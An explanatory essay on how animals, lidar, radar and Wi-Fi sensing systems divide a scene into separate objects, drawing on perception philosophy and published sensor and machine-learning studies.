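The cross-modal tests used a few rigid objects with sharp surfaces, which should be the easiest to pick out with different senses. None used a swarm, a shrub or a patch of weed. A fish or a bee could also have told the shapes apart by their corners alone.

The experimenters had also separated the objects in advance. Each sphere or cuboid stood behind its own gate, with nothing touching it. The fish showed they could recognise a shape through two senses, but they didn't have to decide where one object ended and the next began. A harder test would use a red bar, half metal and half matched jelly, which would be long by sight and short by the electric sense. Researchers could train fish to choose long bars over short ones, then test whether they treated this bar as long or short.

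Each fish or bee had both senses and had presumably used them throughout its life, whereas Molyneux's imagined person had never seen anything. The animals may have learned from other objects how a corner that feels a certain way usually looks. If so, their success with a new object depends partly on that learning, and it doesn't show that two animals, each with only one of the senses, would divide a scene in the same way.

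A brain can also make two senses agree. Schumacher and colleagues explain that when two senses give slightly different information, the brain often combines them, giving more weight to the more reliable one. If the difference is too large, it keeps them separate, which stops it from merging information from two different objects. Whether an animal treats a sight and an electric image as one thing therefore depends partly on how much they can differ before its brain separates them. One sense can also change how many things another seems to detect. When people see flashes and hear beeps together, the number of beeps affects how many flashes they report.

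Animals that use the same sense can also divide a scene by different rules. Pak (2023), in *Sensorimotor Contingencies*, contrasts two ways to separate a visible object from its background. The first uses motion. As an observer moves, near surfaces shift across the view faster than distant ones, so an abrupt change in speed marks an edge. The second groups areas with similar texture. A dog with a black front half and a white back half would be one object by the first rule but might be two by the second.

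According to Pak, humans, macaques and lemurs use the motion rule, while treeshrews and rats use texture. He appears to be describing *Mice and primates use distinct strategies for visual segmentation* (2023), by Luongo and colleagues, though the rodents in that study were mice, not rats. They showed animals a patterned figure moving in the opposite direction to a patterned background. Primates could find the figure whatever its pattern, but mice had great difficulty and seem to have memorised particular patterns instead.

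Mice see much less sharply than macaques, so the comparison does not hold eyesight constant. But poor eyesight alone doesn't explain the result, since the mice could see the patterns well enough to memorise them. Treeshrews see more sharply than mice and still had trouble with the motion rule. How an animal's brain processes an image can therefore affect which objects it picks out, even when its eyes supply enough information to pick out others.

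### Does agreement show that a boundary is real?

The philosopher William Wimsatt thought agreement between senses is good evidence that a boundary is real. In *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (1981), he called something robust if people can detect, measure or derive it in several independent ways. We see and feel the edges of a table in roughly the same place, and he took this to be the main reason for thinking the table is not an illusion.

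Ian Hacking made a similar case for scientific instruments in *Representing and Intervening* (1983). Electron microscopes show small dense bodies in blood platelets. Fluorescence microscopes, which work by a different physical process, show dots in the same arrangement. Hacking argued that it would be an absurd coincidence if two unrelated processes produced the same false pattern.

The strength of the argument depends on how independent the methods are. Suppose each of three senses has a one-in-ten chance of registering an edge that isn't there. If their errors are independent, all three will make the mistake together one time in a thousand. If the errors always have a common cause, it will happen one time in ten, and the second and third senses add no evidence. Wimsatt warned that methods which look independent often are not. An elephantnose fish's eyes and electric receptors work by very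 different physical processes, which supports his argument, but the same brain combines their signals and has learned to expect certain combinations.

Even if two senses were completely independent, their agreement would not settle which things count as units. People can see and feel the surface of an acorn on an oak, and also the surface of the oak. The same is true of a hermit crab and its shell. Agreement can show that something really changes at a surface, but there are many such surfaces, and an observer still has to choose which to treat as the edge of one thing.

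Kathleen Akins's *Of Sensory Systems and the "Aboutness" of Mental States* (1996) questions philosophers' common assumption that a sense's job is to report accurately on some property of the world. Akins used the sense of temperature as a counterexample. Receptors for warmth and cold are unevenly spread over the skin, and their response depends on how fast the temperature is changing and on what it was before. Lukewarm water therefore feels warm to a hand that has just been in cold water and cool to one that has just been in hot water. This makes the sense a poor thermometer, but it protects the body well from harm. Akins called such senses narcissistic because they signal how things affect the animal.

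If Akins is right, two senses might agree because they serve the same body, not because both have found something in the world. Sight and touch both help an animal avoid bumping into things, so both may emphasise edges that could hurt it. But this explanation fits single receptors better than it fits everything an animal does with them. A signal about the state of a fish's skin would not, by itself, help the fish choose a sphere that it can only see. To transfer what it has learned, the fish also needs information about the object. Akins accepted that people represent a world of lasting objects, but argued that the workings of the senses don't explain how.

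*Information Is Where You Find It* offers a way to accept both points. It defends the psychologist James Gibson's view that perception keeps an animal in touch with the properties of its surroundings that matter to its behaviour. A property can matter to the animal and still belong to the world. Elephantnose fish, for instance, misjudge the distance of spheres, so that a metal one at three centimetres seems as far away as a cube at 4.5. Perfect metal spheres are rare in African rivers, so the fish's rule for distance works where it lives. Even when the fish misjudges the distance, it is right that something is there.

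In *The Interface Theory of Perception* (2015), Donald Hoffman and his colleagues argue that perception doesn't need to match the world to be useful. They compare perceived objects to icons on a computer screen. A blue icon lets someone open a file, but the file isn't blue and isn't located where the icon appears. They also argue that natural selection favours perceptions that guide useful behaviour, and that these will generally drive out perceptions that match the world.

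In a simple example, territories contain between 0 and 100 units of water, with every amount equally likely. The best amount for an animal is 50 units, which is worth 50 points, and the value falls steadily to zero at both extremes. Two animals each choose between two territories, and their senses give them one of two signals about each territory. The first animal's senses distinguish less than 50 units from more than 50. Both kinds of territory are worth 25 points on average, so the signals don't help it choose. The second animal's senses distinguish amounts between 25 and 75 from amounts outside that range, so it can't tell drought from flood. Territories inside the range are worth 37.5 points on average, and those outside are worth 12.5. At least one of its two options is inside the range three times in four, so it averages 31.25 points, compared with 25 for the first animal.

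The best reply to Hoffman is that animals have more than one need. Suppose that on some days the animal also wants as much water as possible, perhaps because it is looking for fish. Drought and flood now have very different effects on it, so the second animal's signals no longer help. An animal with four signals, one for each quarter of the range, can do well on both kinds of day, and its signals follow the actual amount of water. Berke and colleagues (2022) found support for this reply in evolutionary simulations, where selection increasingly favoured perceptions that matched the world as the number of goals grew. An oak's edge similarly matters to a squirrel in several ways, because the squirrel climbs the tree, hides behind it and jumps from it.

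Hoffman could respond that an animal with many needs still perceives only a richer set of icons. Agreement between the senses would then show that one interface is consistent, just as a file's icon and its name on a list open the same file. This would explain why the senses agree, but it doesn't predict where they will stop agreeing. Schumacher and colleagues could predict that a fish would see a red jelly shape but not detect it with its electric sense, because they knew how the jelly reflected light and conducted current. Hoffman can say that conductivity is also part of the human interface, and no experiment on fish will prove him wrong. But then his claim is about the ultimate nature of things, and it adds no reason, beyond those from physics, to expect observers with different sensors to draw different boundaries around the jelly.

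## What do lidar and radar count as one object?

A lidar sends out short pulses of laser light in known directions and works out distance from the delay of the echo, as a bat does. A wall 50 metres away returns the pulse after about 333 nanoseconds (billionths of a second). *MirrorGuard* (2026), a paper on attacks that use mirrors against self-driving cars, explains that combining the distance with the direction of the beam gives a position in three dimensions. The positions from one sweep make up a point cloud.

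A point cloud is a list of places where light bounced back. It doesn't record which points belong to the same object, so software has to group them.

### Clustering by distance

The simplest rule is to group points that are close together. *Lisco* (2017) defines two points as belonging to the same cluster if they are within a chosen distance of each other, and chains of such pairs join into larger clusters. A group with fewer points than a chosen minimum counts as noise. Engineers usually remove the points on the road first, because otherwise a chain of points could run along the ground from one car's tyres to the next car.

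Suppose neighbouring beams are 0.2 degrees apart. They land 3.5 centimetres apart on a surface 10 metres away, and 17 centimetres apart at 50 metres. Two people stand side by side, facing the sensor, with a 20-centimetre gap between them. The threshold is 30 centimetres.

At 10 metres, five or six beams in each row pass through the gap, and the nearest points on the two people are 21 or 24 centimetres apart. This is below the threshold, so the two people form one cluster. At 50 metres, only one or two beams pass through the gap, and the nearest points are 35 or 52 centimetres apart, so the same two people form two clusters. At 90 metres, the beams are 31 centimetres apart, so even neighbouring points in a row on the same person don't join up, and each person starts to break into pieces.

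With a threshold of 60 centimetres, the pair would form one cluster at both 10 and 50 metres. With a threshold of 15 centimetres, it would form two clusters at 10 metres and break into scattered fragments at 50.

Sparser beams can split points into separate objects, because the grouping rule joins two points only if there are others close enough between them. In Weber's compass test, and in the images on an electric fish's skin, a coarser sense makes two things merge instead. So the effect of a coarser sensor depends partly on the grouping rule.

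Engineers choose distance thresholds that suit traffic. *A Technical Survey and Evaluation of Traditional Point Cloud Clustering Methods* (2021) uses half a metre as a compromise between joining close objects and losing parts of sparse ones. *Low Latency Instance Segmentation by Continuous Clustering for LiDAR Sensors* (2023) uses 0.7 metres, which gave the fewest merging and splitting errors in total on a set of street scans. People had already separated the objects in those scans by hand, so their idea of an object helped to set the threshold.

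The minimum size of a cluster also reflects what people care about. *FLIC* (2020) discards clusters of fewer than 100 points, because the objects of interest are cars, pedestrians and other road users. If beams were 0.2 degrees apart horizontally and 0.4 degrees vertically, a person half a metre wide and 1.7 metres tall would return fewer than 100 points beyond about 19 metres, and would be discarded as noise.

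No single threshold suits both a pedestrian and a lorry, so *Clustering is back* (Sautier, Puy and colleagues, 2025) uses a different threshold for each kind of object. A neural network first labels every point by kind, such as car or pedestrian. The method then clusters each kind separately, using the shorter side of a typical object as the threshold. For American cars, the researchers took a typical size of 15.6 by 6.3 feet from the web, so the threshold is 6.3 feet, or 1.9 metres.

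Parked cars are often closer together than that, so the method merges them at first. It then checks whether each cluster fits inside a typical car's outline enlarged by 30 percent, or about 6.2 by 2.5 metres. Two cars side by side don't fit, so it lowers the threshold until they separate. It separated two pedestrians in a bus shelter the same way.

On a German driving dataset, the method scored 64.2 out of 100 for labelling and separating objects, close to the 64.7 scored by the best comparable network trained on hand-separated objects. But the method still depends on human labels, because a network trained on them has to identify what something is before the method can count how many there are. Sautier and colleagues also tried raising the threshold with distance and found no improvement, perhaps because a threshold of nearly two metres is already much wider than the gaps between beams.

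An obstruction can also split one object into two in the lidar data. If a post hides the middle of a lorry, the lidar returns two groups of points with a gap between them. *Towards Multi-Object Detection and Tracking in Urban Scenario under Uncertainties* (2018) describes a method that stores the object's size from before the obstruction and merges groups of points that fit that size. This can wrongly merge two neighbouring objects.

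### Glass, mirrors and dark surfaces

A mirror reflects a lidar pulse onto another object, and the echo returns by the same path. The lidar calculates each point's position as if the pulse had travelled in a straight line, so it places the point behind the mirror. If a person stands three metres in front of a mirror, the points form a second person three metres behind it. These points are as close together as the real ones, so clustering by distance counts an extra person.

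Glass can give three echoes from one lidar pulse. Some light returns from the glass, some bounces off it to an object in front, and some passes through to an object behind. *Mapping with Reflection* (Zhao, Yang and Schwertfeger, 2019) describes a common type of lidar that keeps at most two echoes, the strongest and the last. If the strongest comes from the object in front and the last from the object behind, the glass is missing from the point cloud.

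Zhao and colleagues drove a robot with such a lidar around a building with many windows and glass railings, producing a map of about two million points. They labelled the points by hand and found that 54,396 were reflections, almost three times the 19,769 on the glass that produced them.

Glass is easiest to detect where the beam hits it at a right angle, and its echo fades quickly at other angles. Bats have the same difficulty with smooth vertical plates.

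A reflection still carries information about a real object. Once Zhao and colleagues had worked out where the glass was, they could move the reflected points back across it. In a classroom test, 93 percent of the reflected points that they classified ended up within 15 centimetres of their true positions. The corrected map included the backs of pillars, which the robot could not see directly.

Dark surfaces leave gaps in lidar data because they return weak echoes. For a matt surface wider than the beam, the strength of the echo is proportional to the fraction of light reflected, divided by the square of the distance. At the same distance, black paint that reflects 5 percent of the light returns a sixteenth as much as a white wall that reflects 80 percent, so a lidar can detect the paint only a quarter as far away. If the wall is just detectable at 200 metres, the paint is just detectable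 at 50.

Retroreflectors, such as road signs and safety vests, send light straight back to its source. The echo can be strong enough to spill over into the readings of neighbouring lidar beams, which makes the object look larger than it is. Many number plates are also retroreflective, so a distant black car, whose paint reflects little of the beam, might appear in the point cloud as not much more than its number plate.

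### What radar adds

Radar uses radio waves, and many car radars work at 77 gigahertz, which gives a wavelength of about four millimetres. A radar can separate two objects at different distances only if their echoes arrive far enough apart in time. An extra distance d delays an echo by 2d/c, where c is the speed of light, and a signal with bandwidth B can separate delays of about 1/B. The smallest difference in distance that it can resolve is therefore

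c / (2B)

For a bandwidth of one gigahertz, this is 15 centimetres.

Radar also measures speed through the Doppler effect. An object approaching at speed v raises the frequency of its echo by 2v divided by the wavelength, λ. Observing for a time T separates frequencies that differ by about 1/T, so the smallest difference in speed that the radar can resolve is

λ / (2T)

At 77 gigahertz, an observation of 20 milliseconds gives about 0.1 metres per second.

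*The Radar Ghost Dataset* (Kraus, Scheiner and colleagues, 2024) used a radar of this kind, with a resolution of 15 centimetres in distance, 0.087 metres per second in speed and 1.8 degrees in angle. At 50 metres, 1.8 degrees spans almost 1.6 metres, so the radar could register two people standing side by side at that distance, a metre apart, as one person.

When two people are too close together for a car's radar to separate by position, it can still separate them by speed if one walks towards the car at 1.4 metres per second and the other at 1.1. If they walk towards it at the same speed, the radar detects them as one object. A difference in their speed across the beam doesn't separate them, because the Doppler effect depends only on movement towards or away from the radar.

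Radar can also divide one person into parts by speed. Suppose someone walks at 1.4 metres per second, and each foot is on the ground for 60 percent of a stride. The foot must cover the whole stride in the remaining 40 percent, so it averages 3.5 metres per second while it swings. At one moment, the radar may measure 1.4 metres per second from the torso, zero from one foot and 3.5 or more from the other.

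Software that grouped echoes only by speed would count a pedestrian's torso and two feet as separate objects. To recognise the pedestrian, it has to learn that this pattern of speeds belongs to one body, much as a horseshoe bat can use the rhythm of an insect's wings to tell it apart from leaves.

Kraus and colleagues used a network to sort radar points into real objects, ghosts and background. Without speed measurements, its F1 score for real objects (a combined measure of missed points and false detections) fell from about 94 percent to roughly 60 percent.

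### One pedestrian, four objects

Ghosts result from multipath, in which a signal reaches the receiver by several routes. A wall that scatters light in all directions can be smooth compared with a four-millimetre radar wavelength, so it reflects radar like a mirror.

Suppose a pedestrian stands 15 metres straight ahead of a car, and a smooth wall runs alongside them both, four metres to the left. The pedestrian's mirror image is 17 metres from the car, behind the wall. The radar can receive four echoes:

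| Route of the signal | Apparent distance | Apparent direction |
|---|---|---|
| Straight there and back | 15 m | Straight ahead |
| Out by the wall, straight back | 16 m | Straight ahead |
| Straight out, back by the wall | 16 m | 28 degrees to the left |
| By the wall both ways | 17 m | 28 degrees to the left |

One person thus produces a real echo, a ghost a metre behind them and two ghosts beyond the wall. The radar's distance resolution is easily fine enough to separate these echoes. If the person walks away at one metre per second, the ghosts move away at about 0.94 or 0.88 metres per second, which are also normal walking speeds.

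Kraus and colleagues recorded a pedestrian or cyclist moving near walls, parked cars, a kerb or a guard rail, and labelled 111 recordings by hand. They found about 28,000 groups of at least three points from the real pedestrian or cyclist, and about 13,000 from the three types of ghost in the table. When they tested detectors that had not learned to recognise ghosts, ghosts caused between 36 and 59 percent of each detector's false detections. They had chosen places with strong reflections, so ghosts would be rarer on an ordinary road.

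Radar data are hard for people to read, so the annotators labelled them with the help of camera images, lidar scans and a tool that calculated where a given wall should produce ghosts. The radar alone showed several equally solid-looking pedestrians, and the annotators used the other sensors' data to tell which one was real.

### A flock that looks like a ring

Weather radars detect birds as well as rain. In autumn and winter, tree swallows in North America roost in huge groups, and each group leaves shortly before sunrise. The radar measures the density of whatever is in the air and can't pick out single birds, so the swallows appear as one expanding ring as they fly outwards in every direction.

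In *Detecting and Tracking Communal Bird Roosts in Weather Radar Data* (2020), Cheng, Gabriel and colleagues trained a system to find these rings and follow them from scan to scan. The radius of a ring grew by 6.61 metres per second on average, so a ring would be about eight kilometres across after ten minutes. The Doppler data show birds on the near side approaching the radar and birds on the far side moving away.

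The ring is a useful unit for a biologist because each one corresponds to a single roost. Someone standing under the roost as it empties at dawn would see a swarm of birds instead. The ring forms because many birds leave one place at about the same time and at similar speeds, and no bird has to do anything to keep it together.

Precipitation and wind farms can produce a radar pattern similar to a roost's. Of 678 high-scoring detections, 454 were swallow roosts and 38 were roosts of other birds, but 109 were precipitation and 47 were wind farms. A wind farm returns a strong echo from a small area, and the radar measures a mixture of speeds from its turning blades. Cheng and colleagues removed the wind farms using a database of turbine locations and nearly all the precipitation using another radar measurement.

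Annotators also disagreed about where a roost ended. Some drew their circles tightly along the ring, while others drew them around the outside. For one radar station, the detector scored 9.1 out of 100 against the human labels. When the researchers rescaled its detections to match each annotator's habits, the score rose to 44.8, so much of the apparent error came from differences in how people drew the circles.

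### Objects that people teach

Most detectors for self-driving cars learn from boxes that people have drawn around cars, pedestrians and cyclists. If such a detector picks out the same things as a person, this is weak evidence that the sensor's data divide naturally in that way, because people supplied the division. It shows only that the data contain enough information to reproduce it. (Some systems that sense people by radio learn from cameras in a similar way.)

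Systems that discover objects in unlabelled scans are a better test. *Learning to Detect Mobile Objects from LiDAR Scans Without Labels* (You, Luo and colleagues, 2022) describes an early one called MODEST. It uses scans from several drives along the same street and assumes that traffic will move between drives but buildings won't.

For each point, MODEST counts the lidar points nearby on each drive and works out each drive's share of the total. With T drives and shares p₁ to p_T, the point's persistence score is

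−(p₁ log p₁ + … + p_T log p_T) / log T

Suppose there are four drives. A wall that returns the same number of points each time has four shares of a quarter and scores 1. A car present on only one drive has a single share of 1 and scores 0. If a parking space is full on two drives and empty on the other two, the points there score 0.5.

MODEST groups neighbouring points with similar scores and discards groups that are persistent, underground, floating or too large. It then trains a detector on the remaining groups, uses the detector to relabel the scans, and repeats the process.

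After 40 rounds, MODEST had an average precision of 64.4 out of 100 on one dataset, compared with 69.5 for a detector trained on human labels. Average precision rises when a detector finds more of the objects and falls when it makes false detections. Using change over time to group points improved the score considerably. After ten rounds, MODEST scored 57.3, while a version that grouped points only by distance scored 30.9.

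At best, MODEST found 81 percent of cars, close to the 84 percent found by the detector trained on labels. The gap was wider for pedestrians (42 percent compared with 54) and for trucks and other large vehicles (46 compared with 65). On a dataset with a sparser lidar, MODEST's average precision was about half that of the detector trained on labels.

MODEST's first round often misses parked cars, because a car that is there on every drive looks as permanent as a wall. The later detector can still pick them out as objects because they have the same shape as cars that have moved.

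Over shorter periods, a parked car counts as part of the static scene, like a building. *Automatic Labeling to Generate Training Data for Online LiDAR-based Moving Object Segmentation* (Chen, Mersch and colleagues, 2022) labels only objects that actually move as moving, and groups parked cars with lamps, roads and buildings. *GeLiFiSH* (2026) can get some evidence of movement only from later scans. A car driving away hides the space in front of it, so the lidar can confirm that the car's old position is empty only after it has left. The system therefore labels each scan twice, the second time using the ten scans that follow, but it still treats a parked car as part of the static scene.

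A system can also group lidar points that move together. *SeMoLi: What Moves Together Belongs Together* (2024) describes a network that learns to do this. By this rule, a rider and a bicycle would normally count as one object, and a lorry and its trailer might too. A ring of swallows would not, because birds on opposite sides fly in opposite directions.

### How much do these systems find for themselves?

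MODEST's good scores came from a lenient test. A detection counted as correct if the area it shared with the human-drawn box was at least a quarter of the area the two covered together. *OWL* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports results on another dataset with a stricter test, which required an overlap of 70 percent for vehicles and 50 percent for pedestrians and cyclists. On that test, MODEST scored 6.5 for vehicles, 0.2 for pedestrians and 1.1 for cyclists. The comparison is rough because the datasets differ, but it suggests that MODEST was much better at locating objects than at finding their edges.

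A lidar detects only the side of a car that faces it. You et al. note that their boxes tended to be too small compared with human-drawn ones, which enclose the whole car, including parts that no beam has reached. People can infer the hidden side from what they know about cars. *Learning to Detect Objects from Multi-Agent LiDAR Scans without Manual Labels* (2025) combines scans from several vehicles so that the system has more than one viewpoint.

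OWL, Guo and colleagues' own system, scored 48.1 for vehicles, 29.7 for pedestrians and 32.3 for cyclists on the strict test. It uses no hand-drawn boxes, but it does use a large language model to check whether each proposed object is plausible, given details such as its size and movement. The language model also supplies typical sizes for each category, which OWL can use to replace a doubtful box. This reintroduces human categories, so OWL's success doesn't show that lidar data alone contain those categories.

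In *Emergent 3D Instance Segmentation from Self-Supervised Point Transformers*, Lentsch, Montiel-Marín and colleagues (2026) looked for objects inside a neural network trained on unlabelled point clouds. For each point, they took a list of numbers, called a key, from one of the network's internal layers. They then joined points whose keys were very similar, without using any rule about distance or movement. On the German dataset, the resulting segments scored 0.726 out of 1 for matching human-labelled objects, slightly better than the 0.708 for ordinary clustering by distance.

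The network's final output was much worse than the keys at separating objects. On a dataset with a sparser lidar, grouping by the output gave about 194 segments per scan and a score of 0.273, compared with 466 segments and 0.517 for the keys. Lentsch and colleagues conclude that the output merges neighbouring objects of the same class. It seems to represent what kind of object a point belongs to better than which particular object.

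The keys depend heavily on position. When the researchers removed the part of each key that encodes the point's position, the score on the German dataset fell from 0.726 to 0.236. When they allowed only nearby points to join, the keys and the output did almost equally well, and on the sparser dataset both did about as well as ordinary clustering. Much of what the network learned about objects may therefore be that their points are close together.

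Labels still influenced this system, because the researchers used 250 labelled scans to choose how similar two keys had to be. The method divided each German scan into about 435 segments, but a segment affected the score only if it touched an object that people had labelled. The score would therefore not show whether any of the other segments were well-separated bushes or bins.

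## What does radio sensing through walls detect?

Radios with wavelengths of about 4 to 12 centimetres, including ordinary Wi-Fi routers, can detect a person in the next room, whereas the four-millimetre waves of a car's radar hardly pass through walls. These radios detect movement most easily. Much of the human shape in published pictures of people behind walls comes from engineers' models of the body or from cameras.

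### Why radio passes through walls but not people

When a radio wave meets a surface, the fraction that reflects follows the same formula as for light on glass. Plasterboard has a refractive index of about 1.65 at Wi-Fi frequencies, so each surface reflects about 6 percent of the power, and the board absorbs little of the rest. Flesh is mostly water, which responds strongly to radio waves, and muscle has an index of about 7. It reflects about 56 percent at the surface and absorbs the rest so quickly that only about 1 percent of what enters is left two centimetres in. (Skin and fat change these figures somewhat.)

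Dry clothes also let most of the signal through, so a radio detects a person's outline roughly at the skin, while a camera detects it at the coat. Concrete and damp brick absorb more of the signal than plasterboard, and metal blocks it. But Zhao, Li and colleagues explain in *Through-Wall Human Pose Estimation Using Radio Signals* (2018) that an ordinary wall weakens the signal without changing its structure. A person behind the wall therefore returns much the same pattern as a person in front of it.

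### What a Wi-Fi receiver measures

A Wi-Fi channel consists of many narrow bands called subcarriers. Each transmission begins with a predefined pattern, which the receiver compares with the signal that arrives. As Todt, Morsbach and Strufe (2025) explain in *BFId*, the comparison shows how each subcarrier's strength and phase changed between each pair of sending and receiving antennas. These values are called channel state information, and Wi-Fi devices use them to correct errors.

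Multipath affects Wi-Fi as it does radar. If the paths from sender to receiver have strengths a₁, a₂ and so on, and lengths d₁, d₂ and so on, the value at frequency f is

H(f) = a₁e^(−2πi f d₁/c) + a₂e^(−2πi f d₂/c) + …

The signal from each path can be represented as an arrow. Its length is the signal's strength, and its direction depends on how many wavelengths fit into the path. The receiver measures only the sum of the arrows. If someone's movement makes one path three centimetres longer, which is half a wavelength at 5 gigahertz, that path's arrow reverses direction and the sum changes. The sum is therefore very sensitive to movement, but by itself it doesn't show where the movement was.

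A pixel in a photograph records light from one direction. By contrast, *DensePose From WiFi* (Geng, Huang and De la Torre, 2023) describes each value of channel state information as a summary of the whole scene. We therefore cannot isolate one person's part of the signal the way we can crop a photograph to show one person.

Comparing subcarriers helps to separate the paths, because the arrow of a long path turns faster as the frequency rises. How well this works depends on the width of the channel. By the formula for radar, a 160-megahertz channel, among the widest in common use, can separate reflectors about 0.94 metres apart in distance. The 40-megahertz channel that Geng and colleagues used can separate them only at 3.75 metres. (These figures are for a device that listens to its own echoes. If the sender and receiver are in different places, the total lengths of the paths must differ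 by twice as much.)

Researchers at MIT built radios that use a much wider band than Wi-Fi. *Capturing the Human Figure Through a Wall* (Adib, Hsu and colleagues, 2015) describes one called RF-Capture, which sweeps from 5.46 to 7.24 gigahertz, giving it a resolution of 8.4 centimetres. It can separate an outstretched hand from the chest behind it, while a 160-megahertz Wi-Fi channel would merge them.

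A radio can track a single reflector much more precisely than it can tell two apart. In 100 tests in which people wrote letters in the air behind a wall, RF-Capture located the palm with a median error of 2.2 centimetres, about a quarter of the smallest gap it can resolve between two reflectors.

Sensing became an official function of Wi-Fi in September 2025, when the IEEE 802.11 Working Group, which writes the Wi-Fi standards, published the 802.11bf amendment. In *IEEE 802.11bf*, Ropitault, Blandino and colleagues list detecting a user's presence as an intended application. The amendment covers how devices make and exchange measurements, so other software still has to determine whether a measurement indicates a person. It includes frequencies above 45 gigahertz, where a typical channel width of 2.16 gigahertz gives a resolution of about seven centimetres, but waves at these frequencies pass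 poorly through walls.

### Subtracting the room

The wall in front of a radio returns a strong echo, and so does the furniture behind the wall. RF-Capture records the empty room in advance and subtracts that recording from every later one, which cancels the echoes that haven't changed. The person's echoes remain, along with any others that the person has altered. These include echoes that bounce between the person and a wall, so subtraction doesn't remove the kind of ghosts that car radars pick up.

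RF-Capture subtracts a recording of the empty room, so a person who stands still remains in its data, as does a chair that someone has moved since then. An engineer who can't empty the room can subtract a recording from a moment earlier, but this removes a motionless person along with the furniture. In the letter-writing tests, Adib and colleagues ignored all unchanging reflections to follow the palm, so they treated the rest of the writer's body as background.

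A living person is never quite motionless. Suppose the chest moves five millimetres towards the radio with each breath. The path there and back shortens by one centimetre, which turns the arrow by about 77 degrees at RF-Capture's average wavelength of 4.7 centimetres. If x is the movement and λ the wavelength, subtracting a recording made after breathing out from one made after breathing in leaves a signal of

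2 sin(2πx/λ)

times the strength of the chest's own echo. Here that is about 1.2. Breathing therefore shows up clearly, even though the movement is far smaller than the radio's resolution.

The choice of what to subtract from the radio signal determines whether the system detects a sleeper's whole body, only the moving chest, or nothing. The same choice affects how lidar systems that detect movement register parked cars.

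### A body in fragments

The human body reflects five-centimetre radio waves like a mirror, as a smooth wall reflects a car's radar. Only the parts of the body that squarely face the source reflect the signal back to it. The other parts reflect it away, which makes them hard to detect. Bats have the same trouble with metal plates, which can reflect their calls away.

At any moment, RF-Capture detects only a few parts of a person. Its antennas were two metres above the floor, so it could usually detect feet, which reflect the signal upwards, but rarely legs, which reflect it towards the ground. It detected an arm only when the arm tilted upwards. In one recording of someone walking towards it, it detected the right arm at 2.8 metres, but at 2.2 metres it detected the head and left hand and not the right arm.

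The system assembles a figure from 25 such snapshots, taken over two seconds of walking. It finds the chest, which is usually the strongest reflector, and uses it to align the snapshots. It then divides the space around the chest into eight regions for body parts such as the head, lower torso, arms and feet, using fixed sizes such as 35 centimetres for the width of the torso. It adds the snapshots together for the torso and head, but keeps only the clearest snapshot of each limb because adding them would blur the swinging limbs.

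After a person had taken two steps, RF-Capture had found the torso in all 100 tests and each of the other main body parts in at least 92 percent. But it found an arm because its designers had programmed it to search beside the chest. The echoes produced a set of bright patches, and the system used a template to interpret them as parts of one body.

The shape of the antenna array also affects which body parts the system confuses. The array is 60 centimetres wide and 18 centimetres tall, so by the standard formula its beam is about 4 degrees wide and 13 degrees high. At five metres, the beam covers a patch about 35 centimetres wide and 1.2 metres high. When one person stood at that distance and moved one part of the body at a time, RF-Capture identified the right hand as the right leg in 9.4 percent of tests and never as the left hand.

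### Skeletons learned from cameras

Zhao, Li and colleagues, also at MIT, built RF-Pose, which replaced the template with a neural network. People can't recognise the joints of a body in radio data, so they can't mark them there. The researchers therefore attached a web camera to the radio and recorded more than 50 hours of everyday activity in 50 places. An existing vision program marked 14 points on each person in the images, such as the head, elbows and knees. The network learned to reproduce these points from the radio data, and after training it no longer needed the camera.

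RF-Pose scored 62.4 out of 100 for average precision when people were in view, compared with 68.8 for the vision program used to train it. It scored 58.1 for people behind walls, although none of its training examples included a wall between the radio and the person. It had to combine fragments over time, as RF-Capture did. It scored only 30.8 with six frames of radio data, a fifth of a second, and needed 100 frames to reach 62.4.

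The main reason to be careful about this result is that the network learned from labels that a vision program made from camera images. People supplied the units through that program, as they do when they draw the boxes used to train lidar detectors. If the program had marked each person together with the chair they were sitting on, the network might have learned to detect the two as one unit. To find out whether radio data alone would lead a network to pick out limbs or people, researchers would have to train one without such labels.

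A network can't learn a distinction that is missing from its input data. When only a rough match was required, RF-Pose scored 93.3 and the vision program 77.8. Zhao, Li and colleagues attribute the gap to the vision program's false alarms, since it also drew skeletons on posters and on reflections in windows. Radio doesn't pick up the picture on a poster. The network learned the form of a person from camera images, but the radio data helped determine what it counted as a person. RF-Pose failed when metal furniture hid people or when they stood too close together.

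Geng and colleagues used two sets of three antennas of the kind found on cheap routers, and trained a network to map 24 regions of the body's surface from Wi-Fi signals. Image programs produced all the labels for training and testing, so the scores measure how well the Wi-Fi network matched those labels, including any mistakes in them. The network scored 43.5 for finding people, compared with 84.7 for a network that used images.

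It seems surprising that a channel with a resolution of 3.75 metres could reveal the position of a forearm, but the network may have managed this partly by learning which postures are common and which signals go with them. It tended to draw the wrong body parts when someone took up a posture that was rare in the training data, which fits this explanation. The test was also easier than it sounds, because the researchers put a random 80 percent of the samples into the training set. Each sample matched one frame of video at 20 frames per second, so about 96 percent of the test frames had a neighbour in the training set only a twentieth of a second away.

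### New rooms

Testing a network in an unfamiliar room shows how much it has learned about people rather than about one arrangement of furniture. When Geng and colleagues trained their Wi-Fi network on 15 layouts and tested it on another, its score fell from 43.5 to 27.3. The image network's score also fell, from 84.7 to 60.6, but the Wi-Fi network lost a larger share of its score.

The formula for channel state information helps to explain why. If someone moves a filing cabinet, many of the arrows change, so the same person in the same posture gives a different sum. *RePos* (2026) argues that existing methods do not separate the body's structure from its position in the room, and tries to separate them so that only the structure has to carry over. Nectar-feeding bats that failed to recognise a familiar object at a new location may have had a similar problem. *Breaking Coordinate Overfitting*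 (2026) attributes part of the problem to the cameras, since a network trained on them can fit too closely to the relation between the camera's viewpoint and the Wi-Fi devices.

Recent systems still make large errors in new rooms. *WiFi-JEPA* (2026) describes a network trained first on unlabelled Wi-Fi data and then on labelled poses. The researchers tested it in each of three environments after training it in the other two. On average, it misplaced joints by 248 millimetres in an office, 296 in another environment and 428 in a classroom, about half the error of the comparison system. But an adult's elbow and wrist are only about 250 millimetres apart, so in a new room its estimates often don't reliably show which way a forearm is pointing.

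### Recognising people by how they walk

Some systems try to recognise who is walking rather than the shape of the body. RF-Capture told 15 people apart with 88 percent accuracy, using figures recorded over 15 days. Its mistakes suggest it relied largely on height and build. In a test with ten people, it mistook one of the two tallest for the other in 13 percent of cases and never misidentified the shortest.

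The largest such study of Wi-Fi is by Todt and colleagues at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, who see this kind of identification as a threat to privacy. They used beamforming feedback, a compressed report on the radio channel, which devices send to a router so that it can aim its signal. They recorded 197 people walking through a test area and got usable feedback for 161. A network trained on 80 percent of the normal walks identified the walker in the rest with 99.5 percent accuracy. Accuracy was only 82.4 percent with full channel state information, which came from 170 people. The researchers suggest that compression may have removed noise.

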